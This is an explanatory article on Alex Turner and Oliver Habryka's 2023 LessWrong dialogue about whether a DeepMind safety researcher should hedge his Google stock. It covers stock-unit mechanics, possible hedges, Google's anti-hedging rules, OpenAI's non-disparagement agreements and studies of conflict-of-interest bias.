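# Should an AI safety researcher hold shares in the lab? Alex Turner and Oliver Habryka on DeepMind equity

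## What was Turner's problem, and how did the conversation go?

Large technology companies, including Google, pay many of their staff partly in shares. At Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, those staff include AI safety researchers, who work to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. A safety researcher may one day have to recommend something that costs the company money, such as delaying a product. If the researcher's pay depends on the share price, the researcher bears some of that cost. This is a conflict of interest, a private stake that could pull a person's judgment away from their duty.

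In October 2023, Alex Turner was about to join Google DeepMind as a safety researcher, and his offer included a good deal of Google stock. He and Oliver Habryka tried to work out what he should do with this equity, which means pay in the form of company shares or rights to receive them. They published the conversation on LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed AI risk, as *How should TurnTrout handle his DeepMind equity situation?* TurnTrout is Turner's username there. The conversation was online by 27 October, the date of Ben Pace's *Online Dialogues Party* (2023), an event announcement that links to it.

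Turner's doctoral work included theorems on why many different goals would lead an AI agent to seek power. Earlier in 2023 he had popularised steering vectors, a way to change what a language model writes by adding numbers to its internal activations while it runs. By November he was a research scientist on DeepMind's scalable alignment team in the San Francisco Bay Area. He resigned from the company in 2026. Habryka, who helped Turner think the problem through, runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, which hosted their conversation.

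The dialogue format was new that month. LessWrong's *Announcing Dialogues* (2023) introduced it as a space where a few invited people speak with each other, unlike a post by one author or an open comment section. Participants type into a shared document and can see each other's replies as they write them. They can publish after a few exchanges and keep adding to the text. The result reads like two people thinking aloud, who may raise an idea and drop it a few lines later, so the numbers in this dialogue are best read as tentative.

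### How Google pays in stock

Google pays its employees in stock units (RSUs in the industry, GSUs at Google). Each unit is a promise of one share on a set date, if the employee still works there. Google transfers the shares gradually, which is called vesting. Turner's shares would vest monthly over about four years, and he knew from the offer what percentage would vest each month.

Suppose Google wants to grant an employee $240,000 of stock on a day when a share costs $100. It writes 2,400 shares into the offer, and that number stays fixed even if the price changes. If the units vest evenly over 48 months, the employee receives 50 shares a month. Those are worth $5,000 if the price is still $100, $7,500 if it has risen to $150, and $3,000 if it has fallen to $60. Tax authorities treat the value on the vesting day as ordinary pay. If the employee sells the shares later, any capital gain starts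 from that value.

The employee can sell vested shares almost immediately, but can't sell or transfer unvested ones. On the first day in this example, every $1 change in the share price changes the employee's expected pay by $2,400, and they can't avoid that by choosing when to sell. After two years, 1,200 units remain unvested, so the figure falls to $1,200 for someone who has sold all their vested shares. "Exposure" is how much a person's wealth changes when a share price changes. Turner's problem was mostly with his exposure through unvested shares.

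Some readers of the dialogue misunderstood these mechanics, and others corrected them. One commenter believed that big technology companies promise a dollar amount and convert it into shares at the vesting-day price, which would make the stock nearly the same as cash. If that were right, Turner would have had almost no problem to solve. A reader with Google stock replied that the company fixes the number of shares at the grant. Another explained that companies do start from a target in dollars, but that by the time an offer exists on paper it is "just shares". The first commenter conceded the point. In a similar exchange about whether Google employees can sell their stock at all, readers concluded that they can once it vests.

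Habryka added to the confusion by calling Turner's units "stock options" several times. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, and it's worth exercising only if the market price is higher. A stock unit has no purchase price and keeps some value as long as the share does. The mistake doesn't affect the general worry, but it changes how large a hedge needs to be. A hedge is a trade or contract whose gains offset losses on something already held, and whose losses offset its gains. One commenter suggested a technique meant for options, in which someone who holds 100 options of a common type bets against only 50 shares. Someone who did that with 100 stock units would still have half the original exposure.

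### What Turner wanted

Habryka opened by explaining why the stock looked like a problem. For about four years, Turner's net worth would move with Google's overall performance. Given the worldview he and Turner share, that performance probably rises with how much Google invests in artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do most of what people can do) and how hard it races other companies to build it. So a researcher who thinks the race is dangerous would profit from it.

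That second link is weaker. As a commenter pointed out, Google's share price also depends on its advertising business and the wider economy, so holding GOOG (the ticker for the shares Google employees receive) is a fairly imprecise bet on AGI.

Turner agreed with the goal. He wanted to make "clearheaded decisions about deployment and research directions", without a voice in his head adding that he "might get more money for making societally risky plays". Deployment here means releasing AI systems for people to use. Much later in the conversation, he said he also wanted less exposure for standard risk-management reasons, which apply to anyone whose salary and savings depend on one firm.

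Turner's gut response had been to turn the stock down, but he gave two reasons for not doing so. He hadn't realised how large a part of the pay package it was, and he thought it shouldn't be too hard to build a portfolio with a net position in GOOG of about zero, though he said he didn't have much background in such things. Habryka also gave a practical reason to keep the stock. He said that asking for a package without any would be the easiest solution, but that many companies don't like the request, and that Turner might do better by hedging the shares himself than by accepting whatever Google would pay him in place of them.

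Turner's first reason is about money, and his second is a prediction. The rest of the conversation was largely a test of that prediction, which didn't hold up well.

From the start, Habryka aimed only to put Turner in the position he would be in if his pay included no stock. Turner would still have an interest in Google doing well, since Habryka noted that job security and general salary levels there also rise and fall with the company's fortunes. No contract on the shares would remove that interest.

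### The search for a contract

Turner and Habryka first considered selling the shares in advance. An outside buyer would promise a fixed price and pay it each time a batch vested. Habryka immediately saw that the buyer would want Turner to stay at DeepMind so that the shares kept coming, while Turner would no longer gain anything from the stock by staying. He thought the contract should ideally give that incentive back to Turner, since they weren't trying to change Turner's reasons for staying in the job.

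Turner then said he didn't know how long he would be at Google, so he didn't want to commit to delivering the full number of shares. He might also receive more stock for good performance, and he wanted an arrangement that could include it. Habryka thought a contract could end when Turner left and cover any bonus shares.

Most of the ready-made products they considered failed on one or other of these points. Habryka raised futures contracts matched to the vesting dates, and a short sale of the whole four-year amount, which could leave Turner without the money to buy the shares back if the price rose a lot. Turner preferred a collar, a pair of options that together fix a selling price, but he doubted that the market would offer the right terms, and he didn't want to deal with demands for extra collateral. He also wondered whether Google might simply agree to pay him a set dollar value of stock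 at each date. (This is the arrangement that the mistaken commenter thought Google already had.)

The simplest suggestion was for Turner to keep a spreadsheet and donate any gain above the shares' current value to a charity chosen in advance, which needed no counterparty. Habryka called it "dumb" and half meant it as praise. He also said it would cost Turner quite a bit of money in expectation, because Turner would bear the losses and give away the gains. Turner added that if he wanted the charity to have the money, he would still have a conflict of interest, though a smaller one.

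By the end, Habryka had concluded that no very simple instrument was available and that somebody would have to set up a custom contract. He toyed with doing it himself through a small fund that would buy alignment researchers' equity. He thought the commitment would be bearable, since a contract would run four years and more than half of the capital would be freed up after two.

At least one commenter found this too pessimistic. To them, several of the ideas seemed viable, and Turner and Habryka seemed to have dropped them for tangential or fixable reasons. The objection has some merit, because the two men wanted a solution that was cheap, exact and nearly effortless, and they discarded several that were only approximate.

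### What neutrality might cost

Habryka thought the key question was how much of a loss Turner would accept to be neutral. He guessed that it would be really hard to find anyone to take the other side for under 2%, and that a buyer was quite likely at 10%. Turner answered that he was "definitely willing to pay 2%", without giving a maximum. Habryka later guessed that people would pay a premium of something like 5% for a custom contract, and that this could suit both parties.

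If the percentages apply to the value of the grant, then on the invented $240,000 they come to:

| Share of the grant | Cost | What the two men said about it |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $4,800 | Turner would definitely pay it; Habryka thought anything lower really hard to arrange |
| 5% | $12,000 | Habryka's guess at what people would pay |
| 10% | $24,000 | Habryka thought a buyer quite likely |

All of these were guesses, and neither man mentioned a quote from a bank or a dealer. The 5% figure is a guess about what researchers might pay. The two men never discussed whether any investor would have sold the contract at that price.

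Money may not have been the main obstacle. Turner said he cared more about time and stress, and that he would be much less willing if he had to crunch numbers every month and couldn't hand the work to someone he didn't already trust. He also said he didn't much fear "equity-induced drift", his phrase for the stock gradually biasing his judgment, though he thought the risk depended on how much his decisions affected Google's performance and how much say he had over deployment. Habryka, who was more worried, pressed him to plan for success, because Turner might end up among the few people able to halt Google's work on more capable AI. Turner accepted this and thought he could adopt a costlier strategy if he ever became that important.

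### How it ended

Turner wrote the last entry after his contract arrived. He had come across language about Google's insider trading policy, including a ban on employees hedging Google stock. He wrote that he would look into it further, but that "this probably kills most workarounds".

The conversation ends there. Turner did not say what he did with the stock, whether he asked Google for different terms, or whether he made the pledge to charity. He also did not say how large the grant was, so readers can't judge how large the temptation was.

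Neither man proposed a formal rule that Turner disclose his holdings whenever he gave advice or spoke in public on a matter that affected Google. This is a little surprising, since disclosure is easy and people in their circle practise it. The *Filan Cabinet Podcast with Oliver Habryka Transcript* records that Daniel Filan told listeners, before his first question, that he had received money from a fund for which Habryka had done grantmaking and that he used Lightcone's offices for free. Turner had disclosed his own position in a way, by publishing the dialogue under his usual name, but that was a single post from before he had done any of the work, and it contained no amounts.

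The dialogue drew more than thirty comments. Many proposed other ways to cancel the exposure, and some doubted that the exposure mattered. LessWrong users later voted on the best posts of 2023. According to Raemon's *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* (2025), users wrote 6,264 posts that year and nominated 662 of them, and the dialogue was number 197 on a results list numbered from 0 to 213. The top 50 went into the site's "Best of LessWrong" collection. One reviewer thought the post quite important and asked for a follow-up on the specific financial vehicles and legal manoeuvres that would neutralise a person's implicit bets on AI.

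Later posts that link to the dialogue include one by Bilal Chughtai from January 2025 on the reasons for and against doing technical safety work at a frontier lab. Habryka linked to it on 6 November 2023 from *How to (hopefully ethically) make money off of AGI*, which covers the opposite problem, how to gain exposure to AI. That post reached number 70 in the same vote.

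## Could he have cancelled his exposure to Google's share price?

Turner was right that several of the trades he and Habryka discussed would have reduced his net stake in Google to about zero, at least while he stayed in the job. But Google forbids its employees to make those trades, and the remedies it allows leave much of the problem in place.

To compare them, suppose a researcher has 1,000 unvested shares and the price is $100. If the researcher does nothing and then makes a decision that halves the price, they lose $50,000. If the price first rises to $250 and the decision halves it to $125, they lose $125,000. A rise of that size is realistic. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), a document for shareholders to read before they vote, reports a total return of about 204% on the company's shares over the three years to December 2025, which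 means an investment at the start of that period more than tripled.

### Trades that fix the price

The most direct remedy is a contract in which an outside buyer agrees today to pay $100 for each share as it vests. The researcher then receives $100,000 over the four years whether the shares end up at $60 or $150, which removes his exposure to the price. The contract has to cover the shares after they vest, because employees can't transfer unvested units. Alphabet's (2026) agreement for senior executives' performance stock units makes any attempted transfer void.

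The buyer must always have the cash ready, and the contract ends if the researcher leaves. The second condition makes the contract hard to sell, because the researcher is more likely to leave when the buyer is making money than when the buyer is losing it. At $250 a share, the buyer gets each share for $100, but the researcher has less reason to stay than colleagues who earn $250 a share for the same work. At $40, the researcher still collects $100 a share and is happy to stay, while the buyer loses $60 on each one. Turner and Habryka didn't work this through, but it's a reason to think a real buyer would have wanted a discount nearer to 10% than to 2%.

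Short selling needs no special buyer. The researcher borrows 1,000 shares, sells them for $100,000, and returns the borrowed shares in batches as their own shares vest. If they stay for the full four years, they keep the $100,000 whatever the price does. But they could lose money if they leave early. If the price has risen to $250 when they leave with 300 shares vested, they still owe 700 shares, which now cost $175,000 to buy. They sold those 700 for $70,000, so they lose $105,000, far more than the $30,000 they made on the shares that vested. The broker would probably have demanded more collateral long before that, and unvested shares can't serve as collateral because the researcher doesn't own them yet.

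The short sale can also create a new conflict of interest, which neither man mentioned. Suppose 300 shares have vested, the price is still $100, and the researcher expects Google to fire them if they press the stop button. They press it, the price halves, and they spend $35,000 to buy back the 700 shares they had sold for $70,000. This researcher makes $35,000 by stopping the work, so their judgment is no more neutral than before.

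Turner preferred what he called a costless collar, which he described as buying a put and selling a call at the same strike price. A put is an option to sell a share at a fixed price, called the strike price, and a call is an option to buy one at a fixed price. If the strike price is $100 and the shares fall to $60, the researcher uses the put to sell at $100. If they rise to $150, the holder of the call buys them from the researcher at $100. The researcher gets $100 either way, so this is really a forward sale, an agreement to sell at a fixed price on a later date. It is "costless" if the money from selling the call covers the price of the put.

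An ordinary collar has two different strike prices. With a put at $90 and a call at $110, the researcher ends up with between $90,000 and $110,000, and a fall from $100 to $50 costs them $10,000. That might have been enough protection for someone who wanted to think clearly about a stop decision.

Under Turner's version, a researcher who left early would face the same $105,000 loss as the short seller. Turner considered setting up new collars over time, which would limit that loss. In the example, the researcher might hedge only the 250 shares due to vest in the first year. But the other 750 would stay exposed, and if the price fell to $60 in the meantime, the next collar could lock in only about $60 a share.

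One commenter asked whether there wasn't "just literally a financial product for this" and proposed that Turner sell puts to match his vesting dates. Selling puts would have increased his exposure. Someone who sells a put at $100 has to buy the share at $100 if the put's holder wants to sell. If the price halves to $50, a researcher who owns 1,000 shares and has sold puts on another 1,000 loses $50,000 on the shares and another $50,000 on the puts, less whatever they received for selling them.

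The commenter may have meant buying puts. If the researcher buys puts with a strike price of $100, a fall from $100 to $50 costs them only the price of the puts. They still gain from every rise, though, so they have an incentive to help Google race. The puts wouldn't protect them against a fall from $250 to $125, because the shares would still be above the strike price.

### Giving away the gains

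Habryka's spreadsheet idea is an excess pledge, a promise to donate whatever the shares are worth above their price on the day of the pledge. A researcher who pledges when the price is $100 can keep at most $100 a share.

How much the promise helps depends on the share price when the decision comes. If a stop decision halves the price from $100 to $50, the researcher loses $50,000, the same as without the promise. If it halves the price from $250 to $125, the researcher still has $100,000, and the charity bears the whole loss as its portion drops from $150,000 to $25,000.

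Turner objected that he would still care about the charity's income. That is a fair worry when $125,000 is at stake, particularly if the charity works on AI safety. One commenter suggested choosing "some not-too-appealing cause" and asking a few trusted people from different parts of his life to check in on him and call him out if he went wrong. An unappealing cause would weaken the conflict, but the money would then go to something Turner didn't much value.

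A pledge works better if Turner makes it early. His plan to wait until he became important before locking in the value of his shares would work for a forward sale but not for a pledge. If he made the pledge when the shares were at $250, he would be promising to give away only their value above $250 a share, and he would still lose the full $125,000 if the price halved.

The pledge is also expensive, as Habryka noticed. If the price is equally likely to end at $50 or $150, the researcher would get $100,000 on average without a pledge. With one, they would get either $50,000 or $100,000, an average of $75,000. Google's stock normally moves less than this, but even a much narrower spread could cost more than the 2% Turner was definitely willing to pay.

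The commenter Dagon proposed a gentler version, in which the researcher also keeps some "historically-justified growth" above the price at the time of the grant. With a threshold of $130, the researcher would lose $5,000 if the price fell from $250 to $125, which is small enough to ignore for most purposes. Dagon said such agreements generally aren't fully enforceable, but thought they gave people a strong social motivation to follow through.

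### Selling at vest

Dagon's main advice was to sell each batch of shares as soon as it vests. Dagon follows this rule, "at retrospective great cost", and advised Turner not to pay for a hedge on the rest. Another commenter agreed that Turner should at least sell at vest, since that makes sense for diversification even if conflicts of interest don't matter.

Selling shares as they vest stops them from accumulating, but it doesn't remove the exposure from unvested shares, of which 500 remain after two years. After four years, a researcher who sells at vest has no exposure left from this grant, while one who keeps everything still has all 1,000 shares.

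A commenter called nim favoured a slower rule. For stock grants, nim waits until the lower capital gains tax rate applies, which takes a year in the United States, and then sells at a price set in advance. The commenter suggested that Turner could commit to selling everything at that point, keep a fixed dollar amount and donate the rest. Waiting saves little tax on stock units, because the lower rate applies only to gains made after vesting. It also adds exposure, because after two years the researcher would have 250 vested shares waiting for sale on top of the 500 unvested ones. The advice to settle on a rule and then stop thinking about it was better, and would have suited Turner.

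The commenter who said Turner should at least sell his shares as they vest also estimated what it would be worth to shed the unvested ones. They thought an investor with fairly normal risk aversion should be willing to pay about 4% a year, for diversification alone, to avoid holding the stock of a single very large company. They guessed that avoiding the conflict of interest was worth less than another 4% a year, but said this wasn't based on anything concrete.

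MichaelDickens (2022), in *The Risk of Concentrating Wealth in a Single Asset*, estimated a similar figure, 3.7% a year, from returns between 1973 and 2013. By that estimate, a single stock was about as attractive as a guaranteed return of 5.4% a year, and a diversified global portfolio, enlarged with some borrowed money, was about as attractive as a guaranteed 9.1%.

Shares that vest evenly over four years take about two years to arrive on average, so 4% a year comes to roughly 8% of the grant, or $8,000 in the example. That is well above 2% and close to the 10% at which Habryka thought a buyer was quite likely. If the estimate is right, Turner had a good reason to pay for a hedge even if he trusted his own judgment completely. The estimate probably overstates the benefit for many researchers, though, because MichaelDickens was writing about people with most or all of their wealth in one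 asset, and someone with other savings has less to gain.

### Less direct ideas

Other commenters suggested ways to offset the exposure without trading Google's stock. One proposed that Turner leave technology companies out of his other investments and, if that wasn't enough, bet against QQQ, a fund that tracks an index dominated by large technology companies. This might work for everyday price movements, but the commenter admitted that it would fail if Turner were deciding whether to press a button that halved Google's value. If Google makes up 5% of the index and nothing else in it moves, halving Google's price lowers the index by 2.5%. A researcher with $100,000 of Google shares would then lose $50,000, while a $100,000 bet against the index would gain $2,500. For that case the commenter preferred a promise to donate.

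Another commenter argued that holding shares in other companies with a stake in AI would make it matter less to Turner whether Google won. This conflicts with the advice to avoid technology shares. Following that advice would reduce a researcher's stake in AI as a whole, not just in which company wins. A researcher who profits whichever company wins could still be tempted by the risky decisions that Turner worried about.

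Someone else proposed that Turner write his best friend a note promising to sell him a certain number of shares for a certain sum in the next trading window. This is economically the same as the fixed-price contract. The commenter knew that it was technically a derivative (a contract whose value depends on the price of something else) and might be illegal, but doubted this would matter in practice. A variation was for Turner and employees of other companies to short each other's stock. The group would have no exposure, but if Google's price halved, Turner would still lose $50,000 and the employee who shorted Google would gain it. Turner would be neutral only if that employee paid him back, and then they would have a hedging contract. The commenter's own plan was for the group to donate everything to charity.

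One reader wondered whether Turner could let someone else manage his money without telling him whether he owned Google stock. The reply was that everyone at Google gets unvested stock that they can't sell, so he would find it very hard to believe he had none. Another commenter raised impact markets, in which investors or philanthropists pay people for good they have already done. Someone who pressed the stop button might later sell the credit for it. This would add a reward for pressing the button without reducing the exposure, but the commenter didn't think these markets were mature enough to count on.

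### What Google forbids

The sentence about hedging that Turner quoted also appears in Google's code of conduct, last updated in January 2024. Alphabet's *Code of Conduct* lists "a prohibition on hedging Alphabet stock" without limiting it to hedges based on inside information, and has a separate rule against using non-public information for personal gain. The current documents therefore don't support the commenter behind the 4% estimate, who read the ban as covering only hedges based on inside information. That reading is understandable, since the ban belongs to a policy on insider trading.

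The 2026 proxy statement is more explicit. Alphabet prohibits all employees from "any speculative or hedging transactions" in its securities and from similar arrangements designed to offset a fall in their value. Employees also may not sell the stock short, hold it in a margin account (one that lets them borrow from the broker) or use it as collateral for a loan. Alphabet explains the policy for its top executives by saying they should not be able to insulate themselves from a poor share price, a reason unrelated to inside information. Turner wanted that insulation so he could judge risks more clearly.

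This rules out the fixed-price contract, the short sale, the collars and the puts. It also rules out the note to a friend; as another commenter replied, doing it informally would only make Turner less likely to get in trouble. The bet against an index is a little less clear, because it involves a fund and not Alphabet's own shares. But a bet made to cancel Google exposure is designed to offset a fall in the stock, so it very likely breaks the rule too.

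Leaving technology shares out of one's savings should be fine. Buying rivals' shares could conflict with another part of Google's code, where the company tells employees to avoid investments in competitors that might lead them, or appear to lead them, to act against Google. Google generally doesn't object to funds that invest broadly.

The researcher could still sell his shares as they vest. The proxy statement also mentions a ban on "short-term" transactions, but Alphabet's executives set up advance instructions to sell shares when they vest, and Alphabet states that these plans comply with its insider trading policy. One such plan covers up to 154,486 shares from the performance awards of Ruth Porat, the company's president and chief investment officer. Ordinary employees may not trade the stock during blackout windows, but in the example about 21 shares vest each month, so even a two-month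 wait would add only about 42 shares to the researcher's exposure.

The excess pledge should also be allowed. The researcher gives away gains but still bears any loss below the starting price, so the pledge doesn't offset a decrease in value. The ban on pledging shares covers collateral for loans, not promises to charity. But Dagon mentioned that a charity can often borrow against a donor's promise, and a researcher would be wise to ask Google before agreeing to that.

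The figures below are for a researcher who has 1,000 unvested shares and stays in the job. Each hedge or pledge starts when the share price is $100. The figures exclude the cost of buying options and the money from selling them.

| Remedy | Researcher's loss if the price halves from $100 | Researcher's loss if it halves from $250 | Does Google allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or selling at vest | $50,000 | $125,000 | Yes |
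| Fixed-price contract, short sale or same-strike collar | $0 | $0 | No |
| Collar at $90 and $110 | $10,000 | $0 | No |
| Buying puts at $100 | $0 | $125,000 | No |
| Selling puts at $100 | $100,000 | $125,000 | No |
| Excess pledge | $50,000 | $0 | Very probably |

A researcher can combine the pledge with selling shares as they vest. This removes the exposure from vested shares and from any fall that leaves the price above its starting point. The researcher is still exposed to a fall below that point, which is the risk a new employee faces on the first day.

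Habryka's idea of a small fund to buy alignment researchers' equity would have met the same obstacle, because a contract between the fund and a Google employee would be a fixed-price sale, which Google forbids whatever the buyer's motives. The fund could still have been useful at companies without such a ban, but it would have passed the exposure on to whoever financed it. Habryka said he would rather avoid a stake in Google himself, though he thought this mattered less for someone who didn't work there. There is no sign that he ever created the fund, and none of the later posts listed as linking to *How should TurnTrout handle his DeepMind equity situation?* by June 2026 announces one.

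Turner had wondered whether Google itself would give him a set dollar value of stock at each date. The stock plan in Alphabet's 2026 proxy statement requires awards of stock units to refer to a number of shares specified at the grant, which seems to rule this out. But the plan also allows cash awards, which the company may pay in shares, and it leaves Alphabet free to pay people outside the plan. So Google could have given Turner what he wanted without breaking its own rules, if it had been willing to make an exception.

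## Does equity change what a safety researcher does or says?

Habryka and Turner agreed that most of Turner's decisions at Google would have little effect on its share price. Habryka worried about the stop button, because pressing it would have "a huge effect on Google stock".

Turner's plan to wait, and to hedge only if he became important, also depended on his having "retained my alignment at that point". This is the plan's weakness, because if the stock had slowly changed his judgment, he would be using that changed judgment to decide whether he needed the hedge.

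Habryka had a different objection, about trust. He would feel more comfortable giving Turner the stop button if he knew Turner had no financial exposure to Google, and a contract signed years earlier would be the easiest proof. He admitted this probably wouldn't be a major factor in who got the job. Turner would have preferred to give the button to people outside Google. Habryka agreed but didn't expect that to happen.

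One commenter suspected that a hedge would work against Turner, because Google would be slightly more likely to give power to people with "skin in the game". This is plausible, given that Alphabet doesn't want its top executives to protect themselves from a poor share price. A stake might also help a researcher argue for caution inside the company, since colleagues may listen more to someone who would lose money along with them.

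### The argument in the comments

Other readers doubted that the exposure mattered. One asked how much Turner would affect the share price compared with whoever would otherwise have his job, and thought the incentive was too diffuse to worry about much. A self-described executive working on safety at Google said they "basically never" thought about the share price in their normal work. They also thought that nobody could carry out a shutdown alone, and that a crisis calling for one would do damage beyond Google's shares.

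The point about acting alone is partly right. The researcher loses $50,000 if a stop decision halves the share price, but if ten people vote on the decision and each has a one in ten chance of casting the deciding vote, the expected cost of voting to stop is only $5,000. If all ten hold Google stock, however, they all have a financial reason to vote against stopping, so their biases won't cancel out. Habryka had this in mind when he said the effect could be large "in aggregate".

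The point about the wider market is weaker. If a stop lowered other companies' share prices too, the researcher would lose money on their savings as well as on their Google shares. Getting rid of the Google shares would then remove only part of their financial stake in the decision.

The executive made an exception for public communication, where they were very careful. They could imagine causing a public relations disaster that hurt the stock, but not giving a talk good enough to raise it. They didn't say whether owning shares contributed to this caution, and an executive without shares would probably be careful too.

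Habryka replied that he expected governments to consult safety researchers on regulation, and thought any senior researcher had a decent chance of testifying before Congress. He wanted such a person to feel free to say that Google's AGI programme should be shut down or nationalised, or that Google should be liable for harm its systems cause. A researcher can testify without having the power to stop the programme, so testimony is a more likely test of independence than a decision to stop it.

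Dagon, who had advised Turner to sell his shares as they vested, thought Turner was overestimating how much he could affect the share price and, even more, how much the price would influence him. Dagon thought that having the job, and wanting to align with colleagues and the team's mission, would sway him far more. Dagon added that someone who didn't want to make their employer more valuable should consider working elsewhere. Another commenter had often heard companies describe stock as an incentive, but said "nobody really believed it", because no individual could tell whether they had affected the price.

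Habryka replied that many people in safety roles would prefer their employer to make much less money, or not to exist, but still had good reasons to work there. He accepted that social pressure was stronger than financial pressure, but said it was also much harder to remove. He argued that if removing the social distortion was worth 200 hours of effort, removing the financial one was worth 20.

Those figures were illustrative, but the reasoning holds if the money distorts judgment at least a tenth as much as the social pressure does. However, 20 hours of effort wouldn't have got Turner a hedge that Google's rules allowed.

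### What moved Alphabet's shares in 2026

In the summer of 2026, Alphabet's shares twice fell sharply when prominent AI staff left or changed jobs. In June, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, announced that he was going to OpenAI. Days later, John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, said he was joining Anthropic.

On the following Monday, 22 June, Alphabet closed down 5.08%. It lost about $225 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss in its history, according to *Alphabet shares tumble 5% as Google loses two key AI researchers* (Kim, 2026). A researcher with $100,000 of unvested stock would have lost about $5,000 that day.

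Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts*, linked the fall in Alphabet's shares to what the departures implied about Google's prospects in the AI race. Quartz (2026) reported that an interview in which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described AI as increasingly commoditised had added to the selling. According to Kaohoon International's *Alphabet Sinks 5% Following AI Talent Loss and SpaceX Investment Decline*, a drop in SpaceX shares also hurt Alphabet, which owns about 5% of SpaceX.

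SpaceX probably accounted for a small part of Alphabet's fall. A Fortune headline that week put the drop in SpaceX's value at $400 billion, and 5% of that is $20 billion. Alphabet also did worse than the Nasdaq index and other large technology stocks, according to Thairath's *Google Parent Alphabet Shares Plunge Most in a Year* (2026), so the fall wasn't just due to a bad day for technology companies.

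The second fall came on 5 August, when Demis Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left. *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the shares fell 4% that day. *Alphabet shares fall 5% as AI pioneer Jeff Dean exits* (2026) reports that they had been down 5.4% at one point, and that three other senior Google researchers were joining Dean's new company.

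These falls don't show that a safety researcher can move the price. Shazeer and Jumper were famous for building AI systems, and they went to direct competitors. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* explains that labs want such people for their judgment about which ideas to pursue, experience running enormous experiments and ability to attract other scientists. So investors had reason to think Google's future models would be worse and its rivals' better. A typical safety researcher's resignation would give them much less reason to think so.

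Hassabis is a less clear case, because he cares a lot about preventing AI from causing catastrophic harm. But he also ran the lab, and Albergotti linked the fall to doubts about Google's standing in the race.

A bigger fall in July had nothing to do with staff. Alphabet's shares dropped 7% in a day after the company announced another increase in spending on chips and data centres, while the whole market was also falling (The Information, 2026, *Wall Street Sends Google a Message*). This fits the view that ordinary business news and the economy usually affect the share price more than anything a safety researcher does.

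Still, the 5% fall in Alphabet's value in June somewhat supports Habryka's claim about the stop button. If the loss of two researchers can help cause a fall of that size, a halt to all work on more capable AI could plausibly cause a much larger one.

### Equity and criticism at OpenAI

In the best-known case of an AI company using equity to discourage criticism, the pressure came from a contract and had little to do with the share price. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or acknowledge that the agreement existed. Piper wrote, in a passage Willison reproduced on his blog, that anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which was likely worth millions of dollars.

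*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post that appeared soon afterwards, estimated that more than 500 people may have signed. The estimate was based on a list of former employees, some of whom had gone on to evaluate AI systems or work on AI policy, including in government. Those who signed couldn't explain their silence, so outsiders could easily assume they had no serious complaints.

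OpenAI could make this threat partly because its equity wasn't listed on a stock exchange. One former employee recalled having only occasional chances to sell, and not being allowed to donate the equity or give it to a colleague. Google employees can sell vested shares on the open market. A commenter who brought up OpenAI on Turner's dialogue was told that Google DeepMind has no such agreements.

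Criticising the company puts far more money at risk under OpenAI's terms than it does for a holder of Google shares. Suppose two researchers each have $1 million in vested equity. The one under OpenAI's terms could lose all of it for criticising the company, even if the criticism did no harm. The one with Google shares would lose $10,000 if their criticism lowered the price by 1%, or nothing if they had already sold.

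Unvested shares give a Google employee more reason to keep quiet, because anyone Google fires for speaking out loses all their unvested shares. The fixed-price contract that Turner and Habryka discussed wouldn't have helped, because it ended when the job ended.

After Piper's report, OpenAI said it would not take vested equity from people who refused to sign the agreement. It also emailed former employees, releasing some from the ban on criticism but telling others only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. One recipient was now allowed to criticise OpenAI but apparently still couldn't mention the agreement, and wrote back to ask for permission to mention it. When the LessWrong post appeared, only five people had publicly reported their release.

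It's hard to tell how much criticism the threat prevented. One former employee, who had since joined the AI evaluation organisation METR, had signed the agreement and later sold their equity. They couldn't recall the financial penalties ever affecting a decision, and had assumed the terms didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism.

In this person's experience, three things did more than equity to restrain criticism of AI labs: confidentiality agreements, the labs' informal power to make life harder for critics or their colleagues, and researchers' wish to be seen as neutral experts. This is good evidence for Dagon's view that equity isn't the main pressure. But they also said it had never occurred to them that OpenAI could take their equity back, so their experience is little evidence of how people behave when they know a lab can do that.

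A job at Google does not always keep people quiet either. Turner was still working there in 2026 when he pressed the company to stop serving some US government agencies, as he recounts in *Why I left Google DeepMind*.

### Does the money matter, or just the job?

Experiments outside AI also give Dagon some support. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010), Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman gave 139 professional auditors five invented cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. They told half that the company had hired them and the other half that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second 21%, although nobody had a real client to please.

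A second experiment tested the effect of money directly. Moore and colleagues put 112 volunteers into groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, to negotiate the sale of a fictional company. Some agents received a flat $9. Others received $3 plus 50 cents for every $1 million the price moved in their client's favour, and a third set depended on their client to reward them with future business.

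Each agent then gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value, with a $3 bonus for coming within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million. The sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents $9.8 million. How the agents were paid made no significant difference. Even agents on a flat fee, who gained nothing from a biased estimate, gave estimates that favoured their client.

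The agents knew their role had affected them, but not by how much. On average, the buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by $0.13 million, but those estimates were $4.2 million below the experts' figure. This is a reason for caution about Turner's low estimate of his own risk of drift and the executive's report that they almost never think about the share price. Both people may be sincere and still underestimate the effect.

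The finding about roles probably applies well to a lab, since a safety researcher works with the same colleagues for years, while these volunteers played their roles for a single session. The finding about money applies less well. The experiment split only 56 agents across six combinations of role and pay, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. And how people behave for 50 cents per $1 million is a poor guide to how they behave with a few hundred thousand dollars at stake.

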